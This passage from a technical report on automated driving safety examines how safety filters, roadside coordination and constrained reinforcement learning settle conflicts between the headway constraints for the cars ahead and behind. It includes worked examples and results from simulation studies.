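The comparison that isolates the effect of cooperation uses a single surge of 2.5 m/s² for 4.5 seconds, with and without the first automated car's help. With cooperation, both automated cars sped up and nobody collided. The paper gives conflicting results for the case without cooperation. It first reports that the cars avoided a collision, though with the driver's safety margin below zero, but a few sentences later it reports that the first automated car failed to respond and a collision resulted. Cooperation did better under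 either account, but it matters a good deal whether it prevented a crash or an uncomfortably short gap.

The benefit comes from spreading the lost space over more gaps, as a calculation with the same surge shows. The surging driver gains about 25 m on the traffic ahead. If only the second automated car responds, the gaps in front of it and behind it shrink from a total of 40 m to 15 m. If the first automated car also moves up, and the human driver between the two follows it, the 25 m is spread over four gaps with a total of 80 m. An even split would then leave almost 14 m in each gap instead of about 7 m.

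Cooperation therefore removes the conflict if there is spare road further ahead, and otherwise shifts it to the cars in front. The cars at the front of a dense queue have no room to give, however well they coordinate. Even when there is room, the human driver in the middle has to speed up promptly before the people behind can benefit. Until then, an automated car closes in on this driver from behind because of a mistake made two cars back. The driver ahead of the first automated car also ends up with less space behind.

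The filter gave better protection in emergencies, but in ordinary driving it made the line of cars track its leader somewhat less closely. When the leader's speed rose and fell in waves, the two automated cars kept an average headway of 2.10 seconds with the filter, compared with 1.98 seconds for the learned controllers alone. The average difference in speed from the leader rose from 3.17 to 3.83 m/s, the highest of the five methods tested.

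A bigger obstacle is that Zhou and colleagues assume every car in this line, including those with human drivers, can transmit its speed and position. They also have to train a new model for each number and arrangement of automated cars, and the arrangement can change whenever somebody overtakes. They acknowledge that the need to retrain makes the method difficult to use in real traffic.

Yu and colleagues tested a milder version of the communication problem. Their automated car knew the followers' speeds but had to estimate their gaps, and both estimates started 6 m too high. A filter that treated the estimates as correct could let the safety margins fall below zero. Including the largest possible error in the constraints made the car behave more safely but required more margin at the start. In both studies, the automated cars still receive live data about the drivers behind them. If those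 drivers' cars transmit nothing, an automated car has to rely on its own sensors, and the second follower may be hidden behind the first.

### A roadside unit that chooses who goes

All the simulations so far used a single lane of cars in a fixed order. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation at junctions, merges and lane changes in the driving simulator CARLA. Its system, CoSafe, does not directly address the problem of two gaps in a lane, but it shows what happens to conflicts when automated cars stop settling them one by one.

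Each automated car sends its planned path to a roadside computer. The computer combines these plans with predictions for human-driven cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and checks the next 3 seconds for collisions and missed stop signals. It also looks for deadlocks, in which cars wait for each other in a circle, and for cars that have stopped without a reason. It sends replacement paths only to automated cars whose plans are unsafe, and chooses paths that do not conflict with each other.

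Wang and colleagues tried this with seven existing driving systems on 46 routes, each with two to eight automated cars among other traffic. Safety violations fell by 87.80%, collisions from 371 to 30, and deadlocks from 56 to 18. Two of the systems, UniAD and VAD, accounted for 275 of the original collisions, so the drop in collisions mostly reflects how much CoSafe helped those two.

For three of the systems, Wang and colleagues also tested ARGUS, an earlier safety system that takes over one car at a time without coordinating it with the others:

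| Driving system | Collisions alone | With ARGUS | With CoSafe | Deadlocks alone | With ARGUS | With CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| UniAD | 142 | 25 | 12 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| VAD | 133 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 5 |

ARGUS prevented most of the collisions, but the number of deadlocks rose from 14 to 40. Giving way was sensible for each car individually, but the cars blocked the road when they all did it. CoSafe reduced the total numbers of collisions and deadlocks, although VAD had more deadlocks with CoSafe than without it. Wang and colleagues explain that in the remaining cases the cars were already too close for any forward path to work. CoSafe then commands all the unsafe cars to stop, which often leads to a standstill instead of a collision.

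That is a good trade-off in most traffic, but it moves the conflict without removing it. A separate test shows how much the coordination matters. When each unsafe TCP car picked its own best replacement path, using the same shared information, there were 82 collisions, almost four times as many as with no safety system. Giving priority to the car that would arrive first reduced collisions to 18, and the full search for compatible paths reduced them to 2.

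The system tolerated imperfect communication fairly well. TCP had 6 collisions when messages from the roadside were delayed by half a second, and 3 when 30% of the messages were lost. But every automated car must accept instructions from the roadside, and the protection exists only where there is a roadside unit.

CoSafe does not coordinate the human-driven cars. It treats their predicted paths as fixed and discards replacement paths that would hit them, except for braking, which always remains available as a last resort. If every other path fails, the roadside unit can therefore tell an automated car to brake even when it predicts that the driver behind will hit the car. Wang and colleagues count all collisions together, so their results do not show how often a human driver hit an automated car from behind after it was told to stop for the sake of the traffic ahead.

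## How does training settle which constraint a learned controller breaks?

CoSafe stops the cars when it finds no safe path, because its designers wrote that rule. A controller that learns by trial and error may have no such rule, in which case its training determines which constraint it breaks.

In the earlier worked example, the gap ahead allowed the automated car no acceleration (u ≤ 0), while the follower's gap required at least 1.5 m/s². How a learned controller divides that 1.5 m/s² shortfall between the two drivers can depend on training details that nobody chose with safety in mind.

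### Fixed penalties in the reward

Suppose that the reward includes a penalty for each broken constraint. If the penalties grow with the square of the shortfall and are large compared with the rest of the reward, the controller learns an acceleration of about

$$u = \frac{1.5\, w_{\text{behind}}}{w_{\text{ahead}} + w_{\text{behind}}}$$

where the w's are the penalty weights. Equal weights give 0.75 m/s², as they did in the filter. Here too, the split depends on squaring the shortfall. With unsquared penalties, the controller goes all the way to 0 or to 1.5, depending on which weight is larger. A weight of 101 against 100 is enough, unless another part of the reward tips the balance back.

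Real rewards are rarely this symmetrical. Zhou and colleagues let the car's manufacturer or operator choose the weights on smoothness, efficiency and safety, but no choice would protect the gap behind the car, because the reward has no term for it. The safety term covers only the automated car's time to collision with the car ahead. The reward depends on the followers only through their speeds, so it is the same whether a driver at a given speed is 5 m or 50 m behind. In the worked example, this reward favours slowing down to match the leader, while the follower's constraint requires the car to speed up, so the follower's protection has to come from the filter.

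Giving safety and smoothness the same weight also doesn't make them equally important. With equal weights, the penalty is about 1.4 points per step for a time to collision of 1 second, but 4 points for driving 2 m/s faster than the leader.

How often a situation occurs in training also matters, at least when the controller cannot tell it apart from others. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten the driver behind is already slowing down, so the follower's constraint lets the automated car hold its speed. In the tenth case the driver is looking at a phone, and the constraint requires 1.5 m/s². If the sensors don't detect the difference in time, the controller has to learn one acceleration for all ten cases. With equal squared penalties it learns about 0.14 m/s², which is 9% of what the distracted driver's constraint requires. The designer would have to make the follower's weight ten times larger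 to restore the even split. A controller that could detect the phone could learn a separate response, and the frequency would matter much less.

Fixing the safety weight by hand, so that training adjusts only the others, protects less than it appears to, because training can still raise the weight on speed. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives collision risk half of the total weight and divides the other half between speed, smooth acceleration and motion sickness. The system learns this division from simulated passengers' reactions. Speed starts with a third of that half, but its share could grow to nearly all of it for a passenger who cares only about speed. The controller would then accept up to three times as large a collision penalty for the same gain in speed.

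Mo and colleagues therefore add a supervisor that checks the next 1.5 seconds of each plan. If the plan is unsafe, the supervisor tries a fixed list of commands, and if none of those is safe, it picks the one that delays the first predicted violation longest. The choice does not depend on who would be hit. The supervisor intervened in 1.621% of the time steps during learning, and the full system had no collisions. But a car-following formula controlled all the surrounding cars, so those runs did not include a driver who fails to react.

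### Prices that rise while a constraint is broken

Choosing penalty weights by hand is awkward, so *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) and many later methods adjust them during training. This approach is called constrained reinforcement learning. Each constraint has its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and training alternates between improving the controller at the current weights and updating the weights. As *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes, a weight rises if the controller still breaks the constraint and otherwise falls, though never below zero. The size of each change is the violation multiplied by a step size, η.

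Suppose that the task reward is −u², where u is the car's acceleration, so that it favours a steady speed, and that the only constraint is u ≥ 1.5. With a weight of λ on the constraint, the best acceleration is λ/2. Training raises λ until it reaches 3, where the controller accelerates at exactly 1.5 m/s², so the designer does not have to guess the weight.

Now add the constraint for the gap ahead, u ≤ 0, with its own price. The best acceleration becomes half the difference between the two prices:

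$$u = \frac{\lambda_{\text{behind}} - \lambda_{\text{ahead}}}{2}$$

Between 0 and 1.5 m/s² the controller breaks both constraints, so both prices rise after every round of training. The acceleration stops changing once they rise equally fast, which happens when η_ahead · u equals η_behind · (1.5 − u). Solving for u gives

$$u = \frac{1.5\, \eta_{\text{behind}}}{\eta_{\text{ahead}} + \eta_{\text{behind}}}$$

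If both step sizes are 0.1, the acceleration settles at 0.75 m/s², and each constraint's multiplier keeps rising by 0.075 per round, without limit. If the step size for the follower's constraint is 0.01 instead, the acceleration settles at 0.14 m/s². The step sizes therefore determine which driver the car endangers, as the penalty weights did before.

Engineers usually pick step sizes to keep training stable. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that progress can depend heavily on how fast the constraints' penalty weights change relative to the controller, and that training often oscillates near a constraint's limit. *CSPO* (2026) shows on a toy problem how the standard updates can overshoot. An engineer who saw the penalty weight for the follower's constraint swinging up and down might sensibly reduce its step size, but when the constraints conflict,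 that would leave the driver behind with less room.

The controller handles rare situations even worse than it did under fixed penalties. If only one driver in ten is distracted and the controller cannot tell which, the follower's average shortfall is a tenth as large. The learned penalty weight therefore rises a tenth as fast, and each unit of weight has only a tenth of the effect on the controller. With equal step sizes, the car learns an acceleration of about 0.015 m/s², or 1% of what the distracted driver's constraint requires.

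Mathematical guarantees for these methods usually assume that the constraints don't conflict. For example, the analysis in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) assumes that some policy (a rule for choosing actions) meets every constraint with room to spare. It also assumes a single step size for all the Lagrange multipliers, the weights that training adjusts to penalise violations of each constraint. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain that the multipliers stay bounded because some policy can meet all the constraints. Two multipliers that keep rising together are therefore a useful warning of a conflict if someone monitors them.

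### Capping the prices

A designer can stop the constraints' penalty weights from growing without limit by capping them. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) gives every weight the same cap and assumes that this cap is higher than any weight the solution needs. This is harmless if the constraints are compatible.

When the constraints conflict, both penalty weights eventually reach the cap. The total penalty is then the same for every acceleration from 0 to 1.5 m/s², because reducing the penalty for one driver raises the penalty for the other by the same amount. The task reward therefore determines the acceleration. A reward for steady speed leads to 0, which does nothing to help the follower, while a reward for progress might lead to 1.5 m/s² and send the car towards the leader.

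The length of training then also matters. With step sizes of 0.1 and a cap of 100, the acceleration stays at about 0.75 m/s² until the penalty weight for the follower reaches the cap, after roughly 1,300 rounds. The weight for the gap ahead then catches up, and within another 50 rounds the acceleration falls to about 0.06 m/s². A car trained for 1,300 rounds would therefore behave quite differently towards the driver behind than one trained for 1,400.

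Another way to bound the Lagrange multipliers is to pull each one back towards zero during training. For a method of this kind, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that the amount by which a constraint is still violated at the end equals its multiplier times a constant μ, which sets the strength of the pull. With the same small μ for both constraints, the worked example settles close to 0.75 m/s² whatever the step sizes are. Fixed squared penalties give the same result, with a smaller μ corresponding to heavier penalties. Giving the two constraints different values of μ would change how the violation is divided between them, so the designer is again choosing penalty weights.

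Training can also loosen the limits themselves. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) does this in forecasting, where a model may be unable to meet every error limit at once. The designer still has to choose a penalty for loosening each limit, and training loosens the limit until the benefit of loosening it further no longer exceeds that penalty. The compromise is visible in how far each limit has moved.

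### When a constraint applies only on average

In constrained reinforcement learning, a constraint usually limits an average over many episodes (separate runs of the simulator). It typically allows some violations, such as falling below a minimum headway in at most 1% of episodes.

Suppose the two-gap conflict occurs in 1% of episodes and the controller must break one of the two constraints each time. If each constraint has an allowance of 0.5%, the controller can satisfy both by holding its speed in half of the conflicts and accelerating in the other half. By this measure the constraints do not conflict, even though the controller breaks one driver's constraint every time. If each allowance is 1%, the controller can break the follower's constraint in every conflict and still count as having met both.

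Such a split, in which the car in effect chooses at random between two policies, can be a good solution to the problem as the designer posed it. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that if two policies satisfy a set of average constraints, any mixture of the two does so as well. They also rely on the fact that the best policies for some constrained problems are all randomised.

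A constraint on average cost also permits situations with very high costs, as long as they are rare enough, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The problem is worse if the measure lets good episodes offset bad ones, because giving a driver 10 m too much room in one episode then cancels out giving a driver 10 m too little in the next. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that the net violation can be zero while the total of the individual violations grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Its own guarantees limit cumulative violations but do not ensure that each episode during learning is safe.

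Raising the cost limit does not necessarily increase reward by much. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes tests in which several existing methods had a cost limit of 15 instead of the intended zero. In the easier tasks, including one in which a simulated car drives in a circle, the methods used up the extra allowance and became much less safe without earning much more reward. In the harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but safety clearly declined.

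### Experiments with constraints that pull in opposite directions

Yao and colleagues use "conflicting" in a weaker sense than this report does. They say two constraints conflict when the change to the current policy that would most reduce one violation is largely opposite to the change that would most reduce the other. In their driving example, a lane-keeping constraint conflicts with a minimum speed. A better policy could meet both, so the conflict may disappear later in training.

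They tested this with simulated robots that earn reward for moving quickly around a circle. The robots must stay inside a boundary, below a maximum speed and above a minimum speed. The results for the car with all three constraints, averaged over four training algorithms, were:

| How training combines the constraints | Reward | Worst violation (limit = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All together, each at its own price | 22.29 | 2.94 |
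| One at random in each update | 212.99 | 1.44 |
| Only the most violated one | 4.65 | 2.73 |
| GradS | 197.38 | 0.72 |

GradS, the method that Yao and colleagues propose, sets aside constraints that conflict with or duplicate each other, then picks one of the remaining constraints at random. It did much better than the standard methods, and the same car could meet all three constraints, which suggests that the standard methods failed because training got stuck. Yao and colleagues give the same explanation and describe policies trapped near their starting point. The result is encouraging for conflicts that better training can remove, but it is little evidence about cases where no acceleration can keep two gaps safe. In those cases, setting a constraint aside at random means choosing at random whose safety to disregard.

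In *LOCU*, Lim and Yoo (2026) repeated the circle tasks and made them harder. In the tightest version with duplicated constraints, a simulated ball had to stay between 70% and 90% of its reference speed. Their method met every limit and lost about 21% of its reward, both when they narrowed the range of acceptable behaviour and when they added near-duplicate constraints. The other methods frequently broke constraints and lost 26–49% in one of these settings and 13–32% in the other, so some kept more reward than LOCU but behaved less safely. One family of methods with rising penalties had already failed to follow the circle with only two constraints, so Lim and Yoo left it out of the later tests.

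In one test, Lim and Yoo used a simulated two-legged robot with six constraints. At the start it exceeded its limits on body tilt and height by roughly 30 times. One existing method calculates how much weight to give each constraint while the robot recovers. The large differences in scale distorted that calculation, so the method gave very little weight to the constraints that most needed correcting. They saw similar behaviour with a more modern solver, which flagged only 2 of about 24,900 updates as inaccurate. A numerical problem can therefore determine which constraint the training neglects without producing an error message.

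When a controller breaks constraints, LOCU looks for a change that reduces all the violations at once without worsening any constraint the controller already meets. No such change exists in the two-gap conflict, because accelerating more widens the gap to the follower but narrows the gap to the leader. In the worked example, the update would stop at the edge of the range between 0 and 1.5 m/s², and the starting point would determine which driver is endangered. A controller that began training by braking would stop at 0 and leave too small a gap to the follower, whereas one that began by accelerating hard would stop at 1.5 m/s² and get too close to the leader. Lim and Yoo assume that some policy meets every constraint with a margin, and they do not claim that their method covers this case.

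A learned controller can do much better when its constraints are compatible. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained controllers to keep a simulated quadrotor below a ceiling and between two walls. Each controller was tested from the same 1,000 starting states and met all three constraints in every episode. The method begins from a region where the quadrotor can hover well clear of all three limits. A car caught between a slower leader and a faster follower has no such region to return to.

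### The augmented Lagrangian and a pedestrian who appears suddenly

The augmented Lagrangian method combines a price with a squared penalty. For a violation s, the controller pays

$$\lambda s + \frac{\gamma}{2}s^2$$

and after each round the price λ rises by γs. The constant γ is therefore both the penalty weight and the step size, which makes the method's behaviour in a conflict easier to predict.

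*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) builds on an earlier result for problems whose constraints cannot all be met. With equal penalties, the augmented Lagrangian method converges to the solution with the smallest total violation, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared shortfalls. In the worked example, that solution is again 0.75 m/s², where the total violation is 1.06 m/s², compared with 1.5 m/s² at either end of the range.

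Their own method lets the penalties differ. Training still settles the conflict, but according to an order that somebody has written down. If the penalty on the less important constraint shrinks towards zero relative to the penalty on the more important one, the method satisfies the more important constraint exactly, provided that it can be met on its own. It then makes the other violation as small as possible, and only then imitates the expert as closely as it can. In the worked example, ranking the follower first would give 1.5 m/s², and ranking the gap ahead first would give 0.

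The test case is a toy car that learns by imitation to drive round a stadium-shaped track, where a pedestrian may suddenly appear on a crosswalk. The training data are 1,000 runs by a simulated expert, whose emergency braking varies at random between 2 and 3 m/s². The learned controller has two constraints. Its total acceleration, including braking and cornering, should not exceed 2.5 m/s², and when a pedestrian is visible, it should brake hard enough to stop in time. The two conflict if the pedestrian appears so late that stopping in time requires braking at more than 2.5 m/s².

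Andrews and colleagues trained three controllers and tested them in 2,000 runs:

| Controller | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| The expert whose runs they imitate | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both constraints with equal penalties | 14% |
| Pedestrian ranked first | 0% |

When trained with only the acceleration limit, the car hit pedestrians more often than the expert it learned from, because it could no longer brake as hard as the expert sometimes did. Training can therefore successfully enforce a limit that looks like a precaution while making the car more dangerous. When training treated the acceleration limit and pedestrian avoidance equally, the controller broke both constraints, though less than the expert did, and still hit a pedestrian in 14% of runs. When pedestrian avoidance took priority, the car broke the acceleration limit if it had to and hit nobody.

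What counts as "equal" treatment also depends on how the designer writes the constraints. Andrews and colleagues express the acceleration limit in terms of the square of the acceleration, and the braking requirement in terms of the acceleration itself. Suppose a car driving straight ahead needs to brake at 3 m/s² to stop in time for a pedestrian, but the limit is 2.5 m/s². If both constraints used plain acceleration, the total violation would be smallest at 2.75 m/s², halfway between the two. With the limit squared, it is smallest at about 2.52 m/s², so the car applies only 4% of the extra braking needed. This calculation covers a single moment and leaves out much of the training, but it may help explain why equal penalties improved so little on the expert.

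The ranking should not have this weakness in the long run, because the ratio of the penalties eventually outweighs any difference in units. But the experiment stopped after 15 rounds, when the penalty on the pedestrian constraint was 45 times the other penalty. That constraint also included a safety margin around the pedestrian, which may have made up for some remaining shortfall in braking.

The car started each training run at 1.2 to 1.9 m/s, roughly walking pace, with no other traffic on the track, so nobody was driving close behind when it braked. The experiment therefore tests a conflict between a pedestrian's life and a limit on acceleration, which most people would rank the same way, and not a conflict between two people. Training also applied the constraints at the positions and speeds in the expert's recordings, so the controller learned how hard to brake once the pedestrian was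 visible, but the constraints could not teach it to approach the crosswalk more slowly.

The theory's proof requires a convex problem, which means, among other things, that a blend of any two available controllers is also available. Neural networks of a fixed size do not generally have this property, and training may produce a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that the theory is still informative in practice. Their results fit its predictions, but one toy task cannot show how often a larger network would satisfy the top-ranked constraint.

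### A filter that trains with the controller

Zhou and colleagues train their filter, which has hard constraints, together with the controller, and this gives training some influence over the constraints. The minimum headway stays fixed, but each constraint has a trainable constant k, which has the same role as γ in the barrier condition. A larger k therefore makes the filter intervene later. Training starts with k at 1 for each headway constraint and adjusts the values to increase the reward.

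If the gap behind in the worked example is 26 m instead of 25 m, the follower has 1 m more margin than the automated car, and its constraint requires an acceleration of at least 1.5 − k. With k at 1, that is 0.5 m/s², but the constraint on the gap ahead allows no acceleration, so the two conflict. If training raises k to 1.5, the required acceleration falls to zero and the conflict disappears from the calculation, although the cars, including the distracted driver's, are in the same places.

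The reward favours that change, because it penalises the car for closing in on the leader and has no term for the follower's gap. The mild training runs would also have offered few chances to learn the value of helping a surging follower early. The learned filter still protected the followers in the simulations described earlier, so training evidently did not remove that protection entirely. Adding the follower's time to collision to the reward, or fixing an upper limit on k, would make such a change less likely.

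The constraint that keeps the headway requirement compatible with the car's braking limits also has a trainable constant. It limits the speed at which the car can close in on the leader to the minimum headway multiplied by the maximum braking deceleration. For example, a headway of 0.3 seconds and braking of 5 m/s² give a limit of 1.5 m/s. The constraint has no slack, so the car cannot exceed this limit to make room for the driver behind, however fast that driver is approaching. This protects the guarantee for the gap ahead but leaves the follower with less room.

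### Who bears the violations

Researchers often summarise safety in a single number, which can hide how training has settled a conflict. Yao and colleagues report only the worst of the three violations. The car that scored 2.94 reached almost three times one of its limits, but readers cannot tell from the score whether it was crawling, speeding or leaving the course. Its very low reward suggests that it was often too slow. The GradS average of 0.72 is within the limit, but it includes one training algorithm that scored 1.18, which is over the limit.

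Total collision rates have a similar weakness, because they do not show whether the car hit someone in front or was hit from behind. *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner trained to score possible paths by how closely they resemble human driving and whether they break a constraint. The first version had a constraint against collisions. Adding constraints against leaving the road and getting stuck raised the collision rate from 22.9% to 24.6% on recordings from intersections, where the car also made more progress towards its goal, but lowered it from 30.5% to 27.1% on recordings from traffic jams. Constraints that are not about collisions can therefore make them more or less common, depending on the traffic.

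Suppose two controllers each face the two-gap conflict in 1% of episodes. One breaks the follower's constraint every time, while the other breaks each constraint in half of the conflicts. Both have a total violation rate of 1%, so they would get the same combined safety score. Averaged separately over all episodes, their violation rates for the follower's constraint would be 1% and 0.5%, a difference that is easy to dismiss as noise. Counting only the episodes with a conflict, those rates are 100% and 50%.

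## Can conflicts be prevented before they arise?

Penalties, slack and Lagrange multiplier updates handle a conflict after it has begun. Many conflicts could have been avoided a few seconds earlier, when the car still had an acceptable action. Several research groups therefore try to keep the car out of states that lead to a conflict, usually by adding another constraint.

### A filter that brakes too late

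The simplest case has one required gap and one braking limit. An automated car travels at 25 m/s behind a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s. It must keep a headway of 1.8 seconds and brake no harder than 2 m/s², and its planner proposes a steady speed. The parameter γ, which sets how early the filter intervenes, is 1 per second.

At 25 m/s, the required gap is 45 m. The headway condition first requires braking at a gap of 55 m, which is slightly too late. Under full braking, the closing speed falls by 2 m/s every second and the required gap by 3.6 m every second, so the margin between the actual and required gaps keeps shrinking until the closing speed is down to 3.6 m/s. That takes 3.2 seconds and uses up 10.24 m, slightly more than the 10 m available.

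The filter also brakes gently at first, so the car loses more room. After about 0.55 seconds, the headway condition requires braking harder than the 2 m/s² limit, so no permissible action is left. If the car brakes at its limit anyway, the gap ends up about 2.5 m shorter than required. The mathematical guarantee no longer holds, although nobody is in immediate danger because the headway at that point is still almost 1.7 seconds.

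A smaller γ helps up to a point. With γ at 0.5 per second, the filter starts braking at a margin of 20 m and never needs to brake harder than 1.94 m/s². But if the closing speed were 11 m/s instead of 10, it would need 2.13 m/s² and fail again.

### A constraint that keeps the others solvable

Xu and colleagues found a way to rule out this failure for automated cars merging from two roads. Let b be the hardest braking allowed. The headway condition and the braking limit are compatible as long as the cap on acceleration stays at or above −b, which means

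$$F = v_L - v_0 + \gamma h_0 + \tau b \ge 0$$

F can serve as a barrier function of its own, so they limit how fast it may fall, again with the constant γ. Writing a_L for the leader's acceleration, the condition on F becomes

$$\bigl[a_L - u + \gamma(v_L - v_0 + \tau b)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[v_L - v_0 - \tau u + \gamma h_0\bigr] \ge 0$$

The second bracket is the headway condition, which the program already keeps at zero or more. It is therefore enough to keep the first bracket at zero or more as well:

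$$u \le a_L + \gamma(v_L - v_0 + \tau b)$$

The constraint they add to the program prevents the car from closing in on its leader faster than τb. With a headway τ of 1.8 seconds and braking b of 2 m/s², the limit is 3.6 m/s, the highest closing speed at which full braking can stop the margin from shrinking. The filter that Zhou and colleagues trained with their controller has the same kind of limit.

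The guarantee holds only if the car enters the controlled stretch of road with its required headway, a value of F that is zero or more, and a closing speed within the limit. The car in the worked example is closing at 10 m/s, which is over the limit. Xu and colleagues suggest a zone before this stretch where cars adjust their speeds.

The limit on closing speed does not depend on the gap, so it applies even to a car 300 m behind its leader. This holds the car back significantly when its braking is limited to 2 m/s². With braking at 7 m/s², the closing-speed limit would be 12.6 m/s and would seldom matter.

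The proof also assumes that the car ahead cannot brake harder than b. Automated cars can agree on a common limit by radio, but human drivers cannot. If a human driver ahead brakes at 7 m/s² and the automated car is limited to 2 m/s², braking at that limit may no longer satisfy the added constraint.

A further assumption is that the controller recalculates often enough. It holds each acceleration for a short interval, during which traffic can drift into an infeasible state. Sabouni, Cassandras and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Control of Connected Automated Vehicles with Event-Triggered Control Barrier Functions*, recalculate when the state has changed by a set amount rather than at fixed times. They say this removes the failures caused by the interval, but conflicts between constraints within one optimization program are a separate problem.

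Xu and colleagues simulated a 400 m approach to a merge, with braking limited to 2 m/s². They first ran the filter without the added constraint and recorded which cars it failed for, then reran two of those cases with it. In the first case, a car was following another on the same road. Without the added constraint, the range of accelerations the filter allowed shrank rapidly and was empty at 85 seconds, after which the car broke its headway constraint. With the added constraint, the range began to narrow at 79 seconds, so the car slowed earlier and kept its headway.

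The second car had to merge behind one from the other road. Its required headway grew from zero at the start of the approach to 1.8 seconds at the merging point. The plain filter became infeasible after 63 seconds, and the car could have crashed at the merge three seconds later. With the added constraint, the car merged safely. In both cases the constraint worked where the plain filter failed, but Xu and colleagues chose the cases for that reason, so they do not show how often the constraint is needed.

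The method can handle several constraints at once, but only because each one sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so full braking satisfies them all. The gap to the car behind sets a lower limit instead, so the proof does not extend to a conflict between the front and rear gaps.

### Learning where the filter fails

The derivation above relies on a simple formula for the required gap. Such a formula is usually hard to find for a car that also steers. *Learning Feasibility Constraints for Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Cassandras and Belta, 2023) instead trains a classifier to recognise the states where the filter will fail.

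In one approach, researchers place a simulated robot in thousands of random positions near an obstacle, with different headings and speeds, and run the safety filter from each one. They label a state feasible if the filter finds a solution and infeasible if it doesn't. For awkwardly shaped obstacles, they check 60 steps ahead, because the robot can drive into a corner it cannot get out of. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, then fits a boundary between the two groups. This boundary becomes another barrier constraint, which keeps the robot on the feasible side.

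The first boundary is rough, so they repeat the process with the new constraint in place. The share of filter runs that found no solution fell as follows:

| Round | One circular obstacle | Two overlapping circles |
|---|---|---|
| First, without a learned constraint | 6.65% | 8.11% |
| Second | 5.28% | 1.09% |
| Third | 0.58% | 0.21% |
| Final test | 0.04% | 0.04% |

These figures are shares of states sampled around an obstacle, so they cannot give a rate of failures per hour of driving. The theoretical guarantee also requires a classifier that is always right. After the third round, the classifiers labelled 96% and 92.5% of the test states correctly. Xiao and colleagues accept that no learned classifier can be perfect, but argue that the robot may never reach the states the classifier gets wrong.

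In the driving example, an automated car at 28 m/s had to overtake another travelling at a constant 16 m/s. The automated car had the same very weak controls as the robot, with braking of at most 0.5 m/s². Slowing to the other car's speed would take 24 seconds, and the gap would shrink by 144 m in that time, so the car had to start steering early. Without the learned constraint, the filter stopped having a solution during the approach. With a constraint learned over six rounds, the filter always had a solution and the car overtook.

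This example tests the method on a car with very weak brakes and a single neighbour that never changes speed. Xiao and colleagues learn one constraint for each type of vehicle and apply it to every vehicle of that type. Two neighbours would therefore add two learned constraints, which could conflict with each other. One could sample states with a leader and a follower together. But the follower's driver could then bring about some of the states the classifier marks, even if the automated car did nothing, so the learned boundary would do little to keep the car out of them.

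### Reachability and the lane-swap experiments

Reachability analysis can account for what the other driver might do. It works backwards from a collision to find every state from which the other car could force one, however well the automated car responded. These are the inevitable collision states described earlier, calculated on the assumption that the other driver acts in the worst possible way. The automated car is safe as long as it stays outside this set.

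A cruder method works forwards, marking everywhere the other car could be a few seconds from now so that the automated car can stay out of that area. This soon rules out most of the road, because the method doesn't account for the automated car's ability to react. The backward calculation includes those reactions, so it rules out less of the road.

Leung, Schmerling and colleagues used reachability analysis on a full-size test car (*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, 2019). For each combination of positions, headings and speeds, they calculated a safety value in metres. This is roughly the separation the automated car could still keep if it did its best to avoid a collision while the other car did its best to cause one. A value of −0.3 means the cars would overlap by 30 cm.

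The controller follows its planned path until the safety value falls to 0.05 m. From then on, it may choose only steering and throttle commands that stop the value from falling further, and it picks those closest to the plan. This constraint is soft, meaning that violations are possible but heavily penalized.

In the experiments, an automated car and a human-driven car started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance, as cars do where traffic joins and leaves a motorway at the same place. The average speed was about 8 m/s. For safety, the human-driven car was simulated. Its driver used a joystick and sometimes swerved carelessly into the automated car's path. A controller that only followed the plan did not react to the swerve. One that switched to the strongest possible avoidance went far outside its lane. Leung and colleagues' controller swerved and braked less than the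 one that switched, with almost the same safety score.

The safety value still fell below zero with all three. In one run it dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 m within a few tenths of a second. The calculation had assumed that the car could change its steering angle instantly, but the steering took about 2 seconds to go from one extreme to the other. So the car could be in a state classified as safe and still be unable to carry out the escape.

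A bigger safety buffer would not have solved this. The value was only about 0.5 m when the cars were driving normally side by side, so with a larger buffer the controller would have moved away immediately and never completed the lane swap, even beside a cooperative driver. Even the 0.05 m buffer made the automated car swerve when the other car stayed in its lane but slightly off-centre.

In a simulation, the worst-case, reachability-based controller avoided a collision that a simpler controller did not. The simpler controller assumed that the other car would keep its current speed and direction, and hit that car when it curved into the lane.

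The calculation takes too long to run while driving, so Leung and colleagues did it beforehand and stored the results in a table. It used seven quantities to describe the two cars and took about 70 hours on an eight-core processor, even with a coarse grid of about 10 million points. Adding an eighth quantity with nine steps, such as the steering angle, would make it take at least nine times as long, or about 26 days. A third car would add its position, heading and speed, and the calculation would then take more than a century on the same computer with an equally coarse grid.

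Because of this limitation, Leung and colleagues calculated the safety guarantee for a roadside wall separately from the one for the other car, which brings back the problem of combining guarantees. They acknowledge that absolute safety may be unrealistic on a crowded road, and suggest that the controller should then prefer a slower or glancing collision.

### When another driver cuts in

All these methods rely on the car starting in an acceptable state. Another driver can force it out of that state by moving into the gap ahead. The automated car then violates its headway constraint through no action of its own and has to recover.

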